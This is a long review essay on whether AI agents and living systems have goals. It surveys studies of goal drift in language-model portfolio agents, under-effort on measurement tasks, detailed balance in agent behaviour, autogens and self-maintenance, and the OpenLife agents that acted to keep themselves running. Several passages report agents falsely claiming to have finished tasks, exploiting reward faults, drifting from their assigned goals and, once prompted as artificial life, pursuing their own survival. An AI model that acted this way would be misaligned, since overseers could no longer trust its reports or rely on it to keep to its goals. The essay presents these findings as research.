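A language-model agent usually gets its task in words, so the prompt is the obvious place to look for its specification. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran something close to an intervention test. Their agents managed a simulated portfolio and could maximise profit or minimise emissions, but not both. After the agents had pursued profit for 15 steps, the experimenters rewrote the original system prompt to demand low emissions, leaving the weights and the record of earlier trades unchanged. New messages in the simulation encouraged the agents to pursue profit, so they can't explain any switch to minimising emissions.

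Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and models from OpenAI's GPT family changed course at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before, although the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched. The system prompt therefore sets the goal of some agents much as a dial sets a thermostat's target temperature, while in others the record of their past actions has more influence than the prompt.

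Menon and colleagues also measured how far agents drift from a goal that nobody changes. Their measure is 0 if all the money is in investments that serve the goal, and 1 if none of it is. All the models they tested except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very near 0 for 30 steps, despite messages urging them to do otherwise. But when some of the same models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, they continued its drift, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably recovered.

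Several of the agents that failed had identified the right goal but didn't fully correct their behavior to match it. In a version where the goal was due to change partway through, they put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks they already held.

In another test, a user's message contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and standard Sonnet 4.5 rarely did. Both instructions were plain English in the same input, so the difference between models must come from their weights, which determine how much each part of the text affects the output. In terms of Pattee's account of genes, the prompt corresponds to the stored sequence and the weights to the mechanism that reads it. Reward helped shape those weights during training, though it is no longer present when the model runs.

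A language model can also bring in ends that its prompt doesn't contain. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move around a grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt didn't ask for the key, so this pull must come from training, like the coin agent's pull to the right.

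### Effort and persistence

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes. They first tested each model on small subtasks, then calculated how well it would do on a larger task if it fully used those abilities. A model scores 1 if it matched that prediction and 0 if it did no better than chance. For example, a model that builds a 17-centimetre tower scores two thirds if random choices would give 15 centimetres and full use of its abilities would give 18.

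The tasks used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. To build the tallest tower from two blocks, a model had to measure them, but each measurement had a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. The instructions explained that repeating a measurement would help. Averaging nine measurements of an 8-centimetre block cuts the typical error from 0.8 centimetres to less than 0.3.

All the models took fewer measurements when finding the blocks' heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measures each block once, writes that it should probably measure again, and builds a poor tower anyway. Longer inputs did not fully explain the shortfall. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

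Models did better at carrying out a plan. In one task, Everitt and colleagues replaced a fifth of the models' actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored close to the maximum their abilities allowed, so they must have recovered from many of the disruptions.

These were models from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how hard today's models try. The method also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, a limit that better models won't remove. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly. A model that stops taking measurements early might therefore be pursuing brevity, and doing so effectively.

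A numerical goal gives an agent a clear stopping point. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of distinct valid items and used a separate program to check each one. Agents often submitted duplicates or claimed to have finished before they had. Their success depended heavily on the controller, the program that runs them. In some settings, agents under a standard controller completed no tasks, even when it checked for completion before letting them stop. A controller that kept a list of the outstanding work raised the success rate to between 25% and 50%.

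This supports Kunnas's claim that the loop adds something the bare model lacks. It also shows that the network may do little of the error correction, because ordinary software kept the count in Cai and colleagues' better-performing systems.

### Looking for the goal inside the network

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the goal's position could be recovered from inside GPT-OSS-20B. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it processed a grid. They then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers what each square contained. The probe correctly identified the contents of roughly 70% of squares. Its best estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even on a grid 15 squares wide.

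This made it possible to judge the model's moves by its own apparent map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. This suggests many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The figure needs some caution because, with only four possible moves, a wrong move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by chance.

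After the model wrote out its reasoning, the map became harder to decode, but the model's next move became easier to predict, with accuracy rising from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model seemed to replace a rough picture of the grid with a decision about what to do.

Researchers may be able to read a goal from a network's activations without being able to control the goal by changing them. When Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a grid with the goal in a different place, the model's choices changed only if they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and then only at certain points in the text. Some of those points were in the description of the grid, where replacing every layer comes close to giving the model a different prompt. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. A probe could partly predict how settled a model's choice of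 action was from its activations during reasoning. Disabling parts of single layers changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases, but interventions rarely produced the action the experimenters wanted.

Maar and colleagues could steer a rhyme from a single point in a language model, so these models sometimes have something like a single control. No one seems to have found one yet for goals in a grid, and the model may spread the information about a goal across too many places for one to exist.

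### Agents that seem to roll downhill

Other researchers ignore the inside of the network and treat the agent as a physicist would treat a gas. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) ask whether agents move between states as a system at equilibrium does.

In a sealed bottle half full of water, as many molecules evaporate each second as condense. Detailed balance means that this holds for every pair of states: traffic from one to the other equals traffic back. If π(*f*) is the share of time the system spends in state *f*, and *P*(*f* → *g*) is the probability that its next step from *f* leads to *g*, then:

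π(*f*) × *P*(*f* → *g*) = π(*g*) × *P*(*g* → *f*)

A convection cell breaks this rule, since its liquid keeps going round the same way. Where the rule holds, every state has a height, or potential *V*, that accounts for the difference between the two probabilities:

ln(*P*(*f* → *g*) / *P*(*g* → *f*)) = *V*(*f*) − *V*(*g*)

A downhill step is then more likely than its reverse. The rule is testable because the differences in height around any closed path must add up to zero. Suppose a step from A to B is twice as likely as its reverse, and a step from B to C is three times as likely as its reverse. A step from A to C must then be six times as likely as its reverse.

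#### The word task

Song and colleagues gave models a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 through Z as 26, and asked for another such word. They collected 20,000 answers from each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and GPT-5 Nano produced 645.

Both Claude and Gemini ended up at ATTITUDE. In a separate test with 100 starting points, some nonsense such as TTTTT, 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's reached it within ten steps. Claude rarely left it. Of 3,542 attempts, 3,480 failed because Claude repeated the word or gave one with the wrong total. Another 31 produced PERSONAL, and all 3,500 attempts from PERSONAL led straight back to ATTITUDE. A step down from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE was therefore about 114 times as likely as a step up from ATTITUDE to PERSONAL, which puts PERSONAL ln 114, or 4.7, above ATTITUDE.

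GPT-5 Nano moved around enough for Song and colleagues to test closed paths. They found 140 triplets of words with recorded steps between every pair, and compared the two directions around each triplet. The two directions matched within sampling error.

#### The formula task

The larger experiment used an agent that searches for a formula to fit a set of measurements. Each state is a formula, and several language models take turns proposing the next one. Song and colleagues recorded 50,228 transitions between 7,484 formulas and found 620 closed triplets, which were again consistent with detailed balance.

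They then fitted a potential to the transitions by choosing the heights *V* that minimize the total penalty, to which each step from *f* to *g* adds exp(−(*V*(*f*) − *V*(*g*))/2). A level step adds 1, a step down by 2 adds 0.37, and a step up by 2 adds 2.72. The fitted differences in height correlated with the measured ratios at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Song and colleagues also searched for an explicit rule that calculates a formula's height from features such as its complexity. The best one had 49 adjustable parameters. Of the 9,769 transitions with an estimated probability above 5%, 69.56% went downhill by this rule, 25.83% went uphill and the rest stayed level.

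Song and colleagues used controls to check whether the fitting alone could produce the correlation of 0.92. When they kept the number of steps from each formula but scrambled where the steps led, the correlation fell to 0. For GPT-5 Nano's words, scrambling lowered it from 0.77 to 0.15. They also built agents whose states were strings of random digits, which gave correlations of 0.37 and 0.43 and failed the closed-path test. In three further tasks with words and numbers, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, though two of those tasks supplied only 7 and 15 usable pairs. Detailed balance seems to be a real but approximate tendency in these agents.

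### What kind of gradient is it?

Song and colleagues suggest that language models may work by implicitly learning a potential rather than sets of rules, but their results don't require this explanation. A model that ignored the word it received and drew its answer from a list of words with fixed probabilities would also satisfy detailed balance exactly. The potential of each word would be minus the logarithm of its probability. Claude and Gemini behaved rather like this in the word task, but not entirely. For example, about a third of Claude's attempts from BUZZY gave TURKEY, which it never produced from any other word in the main experiment.

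The potential isn't a physical energy. Writing ATTITUDE takes the computer about as much electricity as writing another word of that length, so its power supply doesn't favour either. The potential also depends on the model and the task. Gemini's potential for DISCIPLINE is only 0.6 above its potential for ATTITUDE, so its steps between them are less than twice as likely in one direction as in the other. For Claude the difference is 6.4, which makes one direction about 600 times as likely. If someone asked for words adding up to 90, ATTITUDE would no longer be a valid answer. These differences in potential must come from training together with the prompt, though Song and colleagues leave open how training shapes them.

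The potential also doesn't measure success at the task. In the formula task, formulas with lower potential did not necessarily fit the measurements better. The models tended to write certain kinds of formula, and a separate program scored how well each one fitted. Someone who knew only the potential could partly predict the agent's next state, but could not tell what the agent was for.

A good fit to a downhill path neither rules out that the agent is telic nor shows that it compares its state with a target, because the heated room and the ball in syrup fitted the same equation. Song and colleagues say the potential reflects how far the model "perceives" a state to be from the goal, but they calculated the potential afterwards from the transitions and did not look for anything inside the model that measures this distance.

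The equilibrium picture may also fail for the agents that most resemble telic systems. Song and colleagues warn that detailed balance need not hold when an agent relies heavily on tools and its surroundings. Messages between agents can have a similar effect. In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) connected two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, so that one received the other's messages and sent none back. One category of output made up about 4% of what either copy wrote alone. In the receiving copy, it rose to about 25%, although the sender still hardly ever produced it. Reversing the order of a fixed set of messages could also change the replies, which a single potential for each copy would not capture.

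Balance between whole words or formulas also doesn't imply balance between the tokens that make them up. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) defines entropy production for generated text, which measures how irreversible a passage is when the order of its tokens or larger blocks is reversed. A sentence can be very unlikely backwards even if an agent moves between finished answers equally easily in both directions.

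### Three systems, three questions

| System | Carries a specification? | Detects and corrects departures? | Depends on its own success to exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | Yes, in the reward or loss | Yes, where the reward registers them | No |
| Network by itself | Yes, in some cases | Not within a single prediction | No |
| Network in a loop | Yes, in the prompt as the weights read it | Often, with help from the surrounding program | Not usually |

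For the network by itself, the answers depend on how much of its surroundings one counts as part of the system. The coin agent's weights do nothing while stored on a disk. In a game, they receive a new picture after every move, so an agent knocked off course can start again from wherever it lands. The maze agents passed the intervention test for carrying a specification, because training the same kind of network differently gave it a different destination. But nobody reset that destination by adjusting one part of a trained network.

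Kunnas holds that the loop also meets his viability condition because failing at a task has consequences, but those consequences usually fall on somebody else. A company may withdraw an agent that keeps failing, but that doesn't give the software a goal of its own. When one of Menon and colleagues' agents drifted into investing in the wrong stocks, the simulated fund missed its target, but the agent's weights didn't change and it could be run again from the same prompt.

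## Self-maintaining systems, chemical and artificial

Some philosophers and biologists think a system has ends of its own only if its activity keeps it in existence. On this view, finding sugar is a success for a bacterium because the cell starves and falls apart without food. By the same standard, profit is not a language-model agent's own end when it manages a simulated fund, because its survival does not depend on the fund's profits. If it mismanages the fund, it can start again from the same prompt.

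*On the naturalisation of teleology* (García-Valdecasas, 2021) traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1790 that the parts of an organism are both causes and effects of one another. A tree's roots, for example, supply its leaves with water, and the leaves supply the roots with sugar. The parts of a watch move one another, but they don't make or repair one another. Kant doubted that science could explain how the parts of an organism do this, but several later theories are attempts to explain it.

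### Autopoiesis

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, meaning self-production. An autopoietic system is a bounded network of processes that produces the components that carry out those processes. In a cell, enzymes make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own components.

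Maturana and Varela nevertheless called living systems "purposeless" and held that purposes exist only in an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind. In an article with Andreas Weber, published in 2002 after Varela's death, he argued that organisms have an intrinsic purpose, which is to maintain themselves.

Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that autopoiesis is an all-or-nothing standard, so a nearly starved cell meets it as fully as a well-fed one, because both are still producing themselves. To act in time, the nearly starved cell has to detect how close it is to the point where it can no longer do so. So on Di Paolo's account, an organism needs something like a thermostat's measured error as well as a self to maintain.

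### Closure of constraints

A more recent theory is more exact about what a self-maintaining system has to produce. In *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*, Bich (2019) explains that it has to produce constraints, which are material structures that channel a process, as a pipe channels water. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction without being changed by it, but the enzyme eventually wears out and the cell has to build another. A system has *closure of constraints* when its constraints depend on one another to be rebuilt. In the simplest case, enzyme A controls the process that makes enzyme B, and B controls the process that makes A.

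The water cycle is also circular, but it doesn't have closure. Each stage supplies material to the next, but the rain that feeds the rivers didn't raise the hills that direct them. Bich excludes dissipative structures for a similar reason, since conditions outside them largely determine what they do. For example, a convection cell depends on the plates above and below it but doesn't make them.

Bich stresses that, for closure, a system needs to produce only some of the conditions it depends on. One of his examples is *Cymothoa exigua*, a parasite that severs the blood vessels in a fish's tongue, attaches itself to the stump and serves as a new tongue. The fish still maintains itself, although another animal now performs one of its functions.

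The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio use closure to explain how an effect can help account for its own cause. A heart exists today partly because it pumped blood yesterday, since the body needs circulation to keep the heart's cells alive. This explanation does not require a future event to act on the present. A thermostat's heating of the room helps explain the thermostat's existence only through an owner who wants to keep it.

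### How the autogen works

Terrence Deacon thinks that mutual production is not enough to give a system an end. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) describe the simplest system they think has one, which they call an autogen. It resembles a virus, but its shell encloses a set of catalysts instead of genes, and it needs no host.

The autogen combines two chemical processes, each of which would stop if it ran alone. In the first, catalyst A speeds up the formation of catalyst B from raw materials, and B speeds up the formation of A. Both accumulate faster and faster until the raw materials run low and the catalysts drift apart. In the second, molecules that fit together assemble into a closed shell, much as a crystal grows. A growing shell uses up the loose molecules around it, so it may stop growing before it closes.

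A by-product links the two, because the reactions that make the catalysts also release shell molecules:

1. Shell molecules become most concentrated where catalysis is fastest.
2. Shells therefore tend to form there and to enclose some of the catalysts.
3. A closed shell cuts the catalysts off from fresh raw materials, which stops catalysis, and keeps them from drifting apart.
4. If something breaks the shell where raw materials are available, catalysis starts again and releases more shell molecules, until a shell closes. If the contents have spread out enough, several shells may form, each with its own catalysts.

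A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the shell contributes. Let *N* be the number of catalyst molecules in a small region, *p* the number of new ones that form per catalyst per hour, and *q* the rate at which they drift away:

d*N*/d*t* = (*p* − *q*) *N*

If *p* is 2 and *q* is 0.5, *N* doubles about every 28 minutes. As the raw materials run low, *p* falls, and growth stops when it reaches 0.5. After that, the catalysts drift away faster than new ones form. A closed shell reduces both *p* and *q* to zero, so the catalysts inside stay together and the raw materials outside remain available.

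The autogen is a theoretical model. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call it "potentially realizable" because living things commonly use both kinds of process it combines, but they report no experiment. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, still present it as a minimal model. Chemists have made something that partly resembles it. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, discuss tiny polymer compartments, described by Katla and colleagues in 2025, that grow and reproduce through light-triggered reactions. López-Díaz and Gershenson see these compartments as a lower bound, a case of reproduction without agency.

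### Why an autogen and not a whirlpool?

Deacon and García-Valdecasas consider the autogen's closed state a target because the system has to work to reach it. On its own, the mutual catalysis would use up its raw materials and the catalysts would scatter. Instead, the autogen ends up as a closed shell that contains what it needs to start again.

They also require a beneficiary. García-Valdecasas argues that when catalysts multiply, no catalyst gains anything, because the new molecules are different individuals from the old ones. He thinks an autogen does benefit as a whole, since its organisation survives damage and the replacement of its molecules. He finds no such whole in a whirlpool, which he says tends to destroy the conditions it needs, though the bathtub experiments showed that this isn't true of every whirlpool. A better contrast is that a closed autogen can lie idle and still rebuild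 itself after it breaks, whereas an empty tub contains nothing that could rebuild the old whirlpool.

An autogen might even carry a specification. Suppose an experimenter opened some autogens and replaced their catalysts with a set whose by-product forms a different shell. The autogens would then build the new kind of shell, much as hybrid tobacco viruses produced coats that matched their RNA. But the autogen has nothing like a sensor. A break restarts catalysis by letting raw materials in, and no part of the system could falsely indicate a break in an intact shell. The autogen would therefore fail Kunnas's test because it lacks a detection channel, while he counts a thermostat with its room as telic. By Deacon's test, the autogen has an end of its own and the thermostat does not.

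The autogen is also odd in that it reaches its target by becoming inert. Once closed, it no longer depends on its own activity to exist and is like a virus particle in this respect. It needs to be active only if something breaks it.

### Too narrow and too broad

The self-maintenance requirement excludes some of the clearest cases of goal-directed behaviour. A guided missile that hits its target destroys itself, so its success can't keep it in existence. Defenders of the requirement accept this exclusion. García-Valdecasas follows the philosopher Peter Hacker, who says that a thermostat has a purpose because somebody designed it for some good. This may settle whose purpose a device serves, but the missile still turns when its target turns, and a pilot trying to escape has to take that into account.

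Organisms also pursue ends that don't keep them alive. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, and a hunger striker refuses food for the sake of a cause. Spawning could be counted as maintaining the salmon's lineage, but then the beneficiary is no longer the individual. The hunger striker's refusal is harder to explain as self-maintenance. A weaker requirement handles both cases better: only a self-maintaining system can have ends of its own, but not all of its ends have to serve its maintenance. The missile still fails this requirement because it doesn't maintain itself.

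The opposite objection is that self-maintenance theories attribute ends to too many systems. García-Valdecasas notes that a set of catalysts that produce one another meets almost every condition for autopoiesis, but doesn't produce a boundary. Maturana and Varela excluded such sets because the sets depend on a container they don't produce. Bich accepts them as "a basic form of closure", even if they rely on tiny pores in rock to keep their molecules together. If closure is enough for having ends, two chemicals that produce each other in a rock pore could have ends of their own. García-Valdecasas reports that Mossio and Bich have even reluctantly allowed that dissipative structures might determine themselves in the relevant sense.

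Requiring a beneficiary avoids this result but may be circular. We seem to need to know which things have interests before we can say that an autogen benefits from its repairs and that loose catalysts don't benefit from multiplying. Bedau's theory had the same gap. García-Valdecasas replies that the autogen is an individual because a higher-order constraint holds its two processes together and resists their separation. This is a real physical difference from the loose catalysts, but the chemistry alone doesn't seem to justify the further claim that staying together is good *for* the autogen.

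### Pursuing an end and owning it

Much of this dispute comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether a system pursues an end, which can be tested by changing its specification and disturbing its progress. The thermostat and the missile both pass this test. The second is whether the end is intrinsic to the system or somebody assigned it, which cannot be settled by testing how the system steers.

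Where a goal came from is a poor guide to whether it belongs to the system pursuing it. A bacterium inherited its tendency to seek sugar from its ancestors, just as a thermostat gets its setting from whoever turned the dial. Defenders of the self-maintenance view have a better argument if they rely on what achieving the goal does for the system. Sugar helps keep the bacterium alive, whereas a warm room does nothing for the thermostat.

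A system can have both assigned ends and ends of its own. A sheepdog rounds up sheep because a shepherd trained it to, but it has its own ends too, such as eating. So showing that someone assigned a system one end doesn't show that it has none of its own. Survival can also be an assigned end. If an engineer programs a robot to return to its charger when its battery runs low, the robot acts to keep itself running, but only because the engineer made that its task.

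### The case against artificial agents

Hamidi and Deacon apply the self-maintenance view to reinforcement learning. An engineer chooses the reward, so the agent's standard of success is, in their words, "borrowed, not generated". Rewarding the agent for curiosity doesn't change this, because an engineer chose that reward too. Hamidi and Deacon argue that even if animals' standards came from evolution, evolution can't be the first source of ends, because it needs organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves. They think the first source is a self-maintaining system such as the autogen.

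López-Díaz and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion about language models. A trained model by itself doesn't make or maintain its hardware, its energy supply or the process that trained it. An organism produces many of the constraints on its own activity, and they cite Jaeger and colleagues (2024) for the idea that it uses these constraints to distinguish disturbances that matter from those that don't. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not claim that only living chemistry can have goals. A language model could be part of a larger machine that repaired itself, but the whole machine would then be the agent.

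They also set a higher standard for agency than for goal-directedness. A system that only restores itself after damage can be goal-directed, but an agent must also use its internal state to prepare for what is likely to happen. They propose several measures to tell the two apart but have not yet validated them.

*On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) argues from physics that digital agents have no motivation of their own. The voltage in a transistor fluctuates slightly all the time, but a digital circuit treats every voltage within a range as the same 0 or 1, so people can copy a program exactly from one machine to another. In living things, according to Kiefer, small fluctuations help generate action, so the "software" can't be separated from the body and dies with it. Researchers call this *mortal computation*. In his view, digital agents' lack of motivation explains why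 they exploit faults in their reward, like a cleaning robot that turns off its camera to avoid seeing any mess.

That explanation is doubtful, because organisms also pursue substitutes for what they need. *E. coli* swims towards methyl-aspartate, a chemical it can't use as food. It is also unclear why the source of the fluctuations should matter. A simulated bacterium that tumbled according to a list of random numbers could still climb a simulated gradient. The more obvious difference is that nothing happens to the computer if the simulated bacterium starves, which is the self-maintenance argument again.

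Kiefer and García-Valdecasas agree that today's computers lack ends of their own, but they disagree about what would give a machine such ends and about which natural systems have them. Kiefer treats a fire as life in an elementary sense because it keeps itself going once lit, whereas García-Valdecasas lists candle flames among the things that have no ends.

### Agents that have to pay their way

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, tried to build language-model agents that act to keep themselves running. They ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks without assigning them tasks. Each agent had a long-term memory and files describing who it was and how it should act. It could rewrite these files, which became part of its input each time it woke up. Every use of the language model cost money from the agent's budget, and the researchers counted running out of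 money as death.

The agents did adjust to these conditions. When posting a lot attracted little response, they wrote less and looked for platforms that suited them better. After one of them ran a command using a password-like key from an unsolicited email, they began to record how far they trusted each contact. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami, the first money any of the agents had earned.

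The agents did not come close to supporting themselves. They began with a fixed balance of $600, which ran out before any of them earned enough to keep going. From 9 May, Masumori and colleagues paid a "basic income" of $15 a day. At that rate, sami's $5 would last eight hours. People also opened accounts for the agents, repaired faults and made software changes the agents requested. One agent's model ran locally, but the other five agents used Claude, Gemini or GPT models, so they also depended on Anthropic, Google or OpenAI to keep those models available. Masumori and colleagues do not claim that the agents achieved closure or autopoiesis. They observe that a model which solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding and solving the problems that would keep it going.

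Masumori and colleagues sorted about 10,500 chat messages to measure how often the agents acted unprompted. They counted a message as spontaneous if nobody else had written in the previous 15 minutes. At first, almost all messages were reactions. The software's default instructions described the agent as a personal assistant and told it not to pursue self-preservation. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed these instructions and told the agents they were artificial life. Spontaneous messages then increased steeply. Masumori and colleagues think the new prompt plausibly explains much of the increase, though other changes around the same time may also have contributed.

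The agents' changes of strategy are good evidence that they pursued ends, but survival was less clearly an end of their own. If the prompt made them try to persist, then survival was partly an assigned end, like the robot's return to its charger. People also wrote the rule that an agent "died" when its budget ran out. Such an agent would still have its memory files, and somebody could restart it by adding money. The strongest evidence that survival was the agents' own end is that each agent rewrote the files that shaped its later behaviour, a small step towards producing its own constraints.

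### Language models that copy themselves

A system can also reproduce without having survival as a goal. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether language models can reproduce and evolve, mostly using very small networks. Each "organism" starts as a short program, its genome. Running the program trains a new network to output the program's own text, and that output becomes the genome of the next generation. The text is therefore both run as instructions and copied, like the description in von Neumann's machine. The network occasionally outputs a wrong character, which acts as a mutation.

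Hintze first followed one lineage for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. The numbers of exact copies were 14, 15 and 14, and every mutation was fatal. In a second version, the genome also included text that the computer ignored. Harmless mutations appeared in this text, and later generations inherited them.

Hintze then let a population of 100 evolve from an ancestor that copied itself badly. Each organism could use 40 units of computing for its own training and for producing offspring, each of which required one unit. The ancestor needed 15.6 units for training, so it could produce 24 offspring. Only about 5.5% of these, or 1.3 on average, were exact copies. After 16 generations, two mutations had spread through the population, and 92% of offspring were exact copies.

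In an earlier trial, Hintze had chosen parents by how little training they did, as a measure of how fast they reproduced. A mutant with damaged genes hardly trained its network at all, so it scored extremely well and took 99 of the 100 places as a parent. But its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the mutant had no way to detect this, so the population died out in the next generation.

Copying a larger model was much less successful. A short genome can't store everything such a model has learned, so the new model has to train on text the old one generates. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest ready-made language models. After training on two billion tokens, the new model copied the genome almost perfectly, but its advantage over guessing on a set of standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. Making this one copy would take about two days on a rented data-centre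 processor, and Hintze considers it infeasible for now to evolve a population of accurate copies.

The replicators relied heavily on outside help. Claude Opus 5.5, working under Hintze's direction, wrote the first genomes and ran the experiments. A surrounding program ran each genome and collected the text from each network, and people supplied the computers. Hintze replies that no organism reproduces without help from its surroundings, and that viruses, for example, need a host. This is a fair reply for his purpose, which is to test a definition of life based on Darwinian evolution, but it doesn't show that the replicators have ends. A network does nothing to keep itself running after it has produced its offspring, and it doesn't check the copies for errors. Selection removes bad copies, because they fail to reproduce.

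The OpenLife agents act to keep themselves running, but people and companies do nearly all their maintenance. Hintze's replicators help produce their successors, but don't act toward any goal. A machine that repaired its own hardware, secured its own power and changed its behaviour when either was at risk would have a much stronger claim to goals of its own, even if an engineer had given it the first one.

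## How precisely the line can be drawn

Deciding whether a system is telic has so far taken judgement, because someone has to say which part, if any, is the specification and which responses count as corrections. Several researchers have tried to replace this judgement with definitions exact enough for a computer to apply. Most of these definitions exclude hurricanes, but only some of them include thermostats.

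### Dennett's stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. Taking the *physical stance* means applying the laws of physics to the thing's physical make-up. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that it works as designed, for example that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. For Dennett, a system has goals to the extent that the intentional stance helps predict what it will do.

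*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three cases. The first is a falling stone. Newton's laws predict its parabola, but assuming that it wants to reach the ground does not. The second, a thermostat, is a borderline case because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The third is a network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network picks moves by reacting to the board, but a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts much of what it does.

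A hurricane is more like the stone. If it had the goal of staying over warm water, we would expect it to avoid land, but it doesn't. A language-model agent is more like AlphaGo's network, since nobody can predict its next action by reading its weights.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. A "device" description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An "agent" description names a goal, and the observer works out which outputs would serve it. Each description gives a probability to the behaviour the observer has seen. If the observer starts by treating agents and devices as equally likely, then:

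P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>)

*M*<sub>g</sub> is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is the same average over the mechanical rules.

Suppose a system makes 20 moves. The observer has one goal description, which gave each move a probability of 0.9, and one mechanical description, which gave each move 0.5. *M*<sub>g</sub> is then 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The odds are about 127,000 to 1 that the system is an agent.

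If someone then finds a better mechanical rule, one that gives each of the 20 moves a probability of 0.95, *M*<sub>d</sub> becomes 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. The probability that the system is an agent falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.36), or 25%, even though its moves have not changed.

The result also depends on how much weight the new rule gets. If it is one of a thousand equally weighted rules and the others predict badly, *M*<sub>d</sub> is only 0.00036, and the probability of an agent is back above 99%. The weight matters less with more data. After about 128 moves of the same kind, the mechanical rule would become a more probable explanation than the goal.

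Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible rules chose each move from the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the goal descriptions made its path about 940 times as probable as the rules did. When it ran in circles, the rules made its path over 200 million times as probable as the goal descriptions did. A triangle that followed the walls seemed at first to have the goal of avoiding them, but a rule for turning at walls predicted its path much better.

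In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When the observer considered only agents with a fixed goal, the mechanical rules predicted the path far better than the agent descriptions did. When the observer also considered agents that occasionally switch goals, the agent descriptions predicted it much better. So a system can count as a device only because the observer didn't consider the right kind of agent.

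A further problem arises if the observer considers every rule that a computer could follow. One of those rules consists of a goal and a program that works out how to reach it. This rule makes exactly the same predictions as the agent description, so the agent description can be better only by being shorter, and its advantage stays below a fixed limit however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider penalising rules that take a long time to compute.

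A language-model agent can be telic or non-telic, depending on the task. A low-emissions goal predicts the trades of most agents that managed a simulated fund. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is finding words whose letters add up to 100, the rule "answer ATTITUDE" predicts its responses better than the goal does, because many other words would serve the goal equally well.

### Would it act differently?

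*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a valve, but it isn't an agent because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example to argue that looking at what a system actually does isn't enough to tell whether it is an agent.

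The main example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

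Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times in four. The two probabilities swap, and after enough trials to learn this, the mouse should set off to the left to end up on the right. The experimenter can also identify the mouse's goal by making the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

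The definition excludes hurricanes. If a film on the sea stopped the wind from evaporating water, the wind would drop, but only because less heat reached the storm. The way the wind depends on heat would not have changed.

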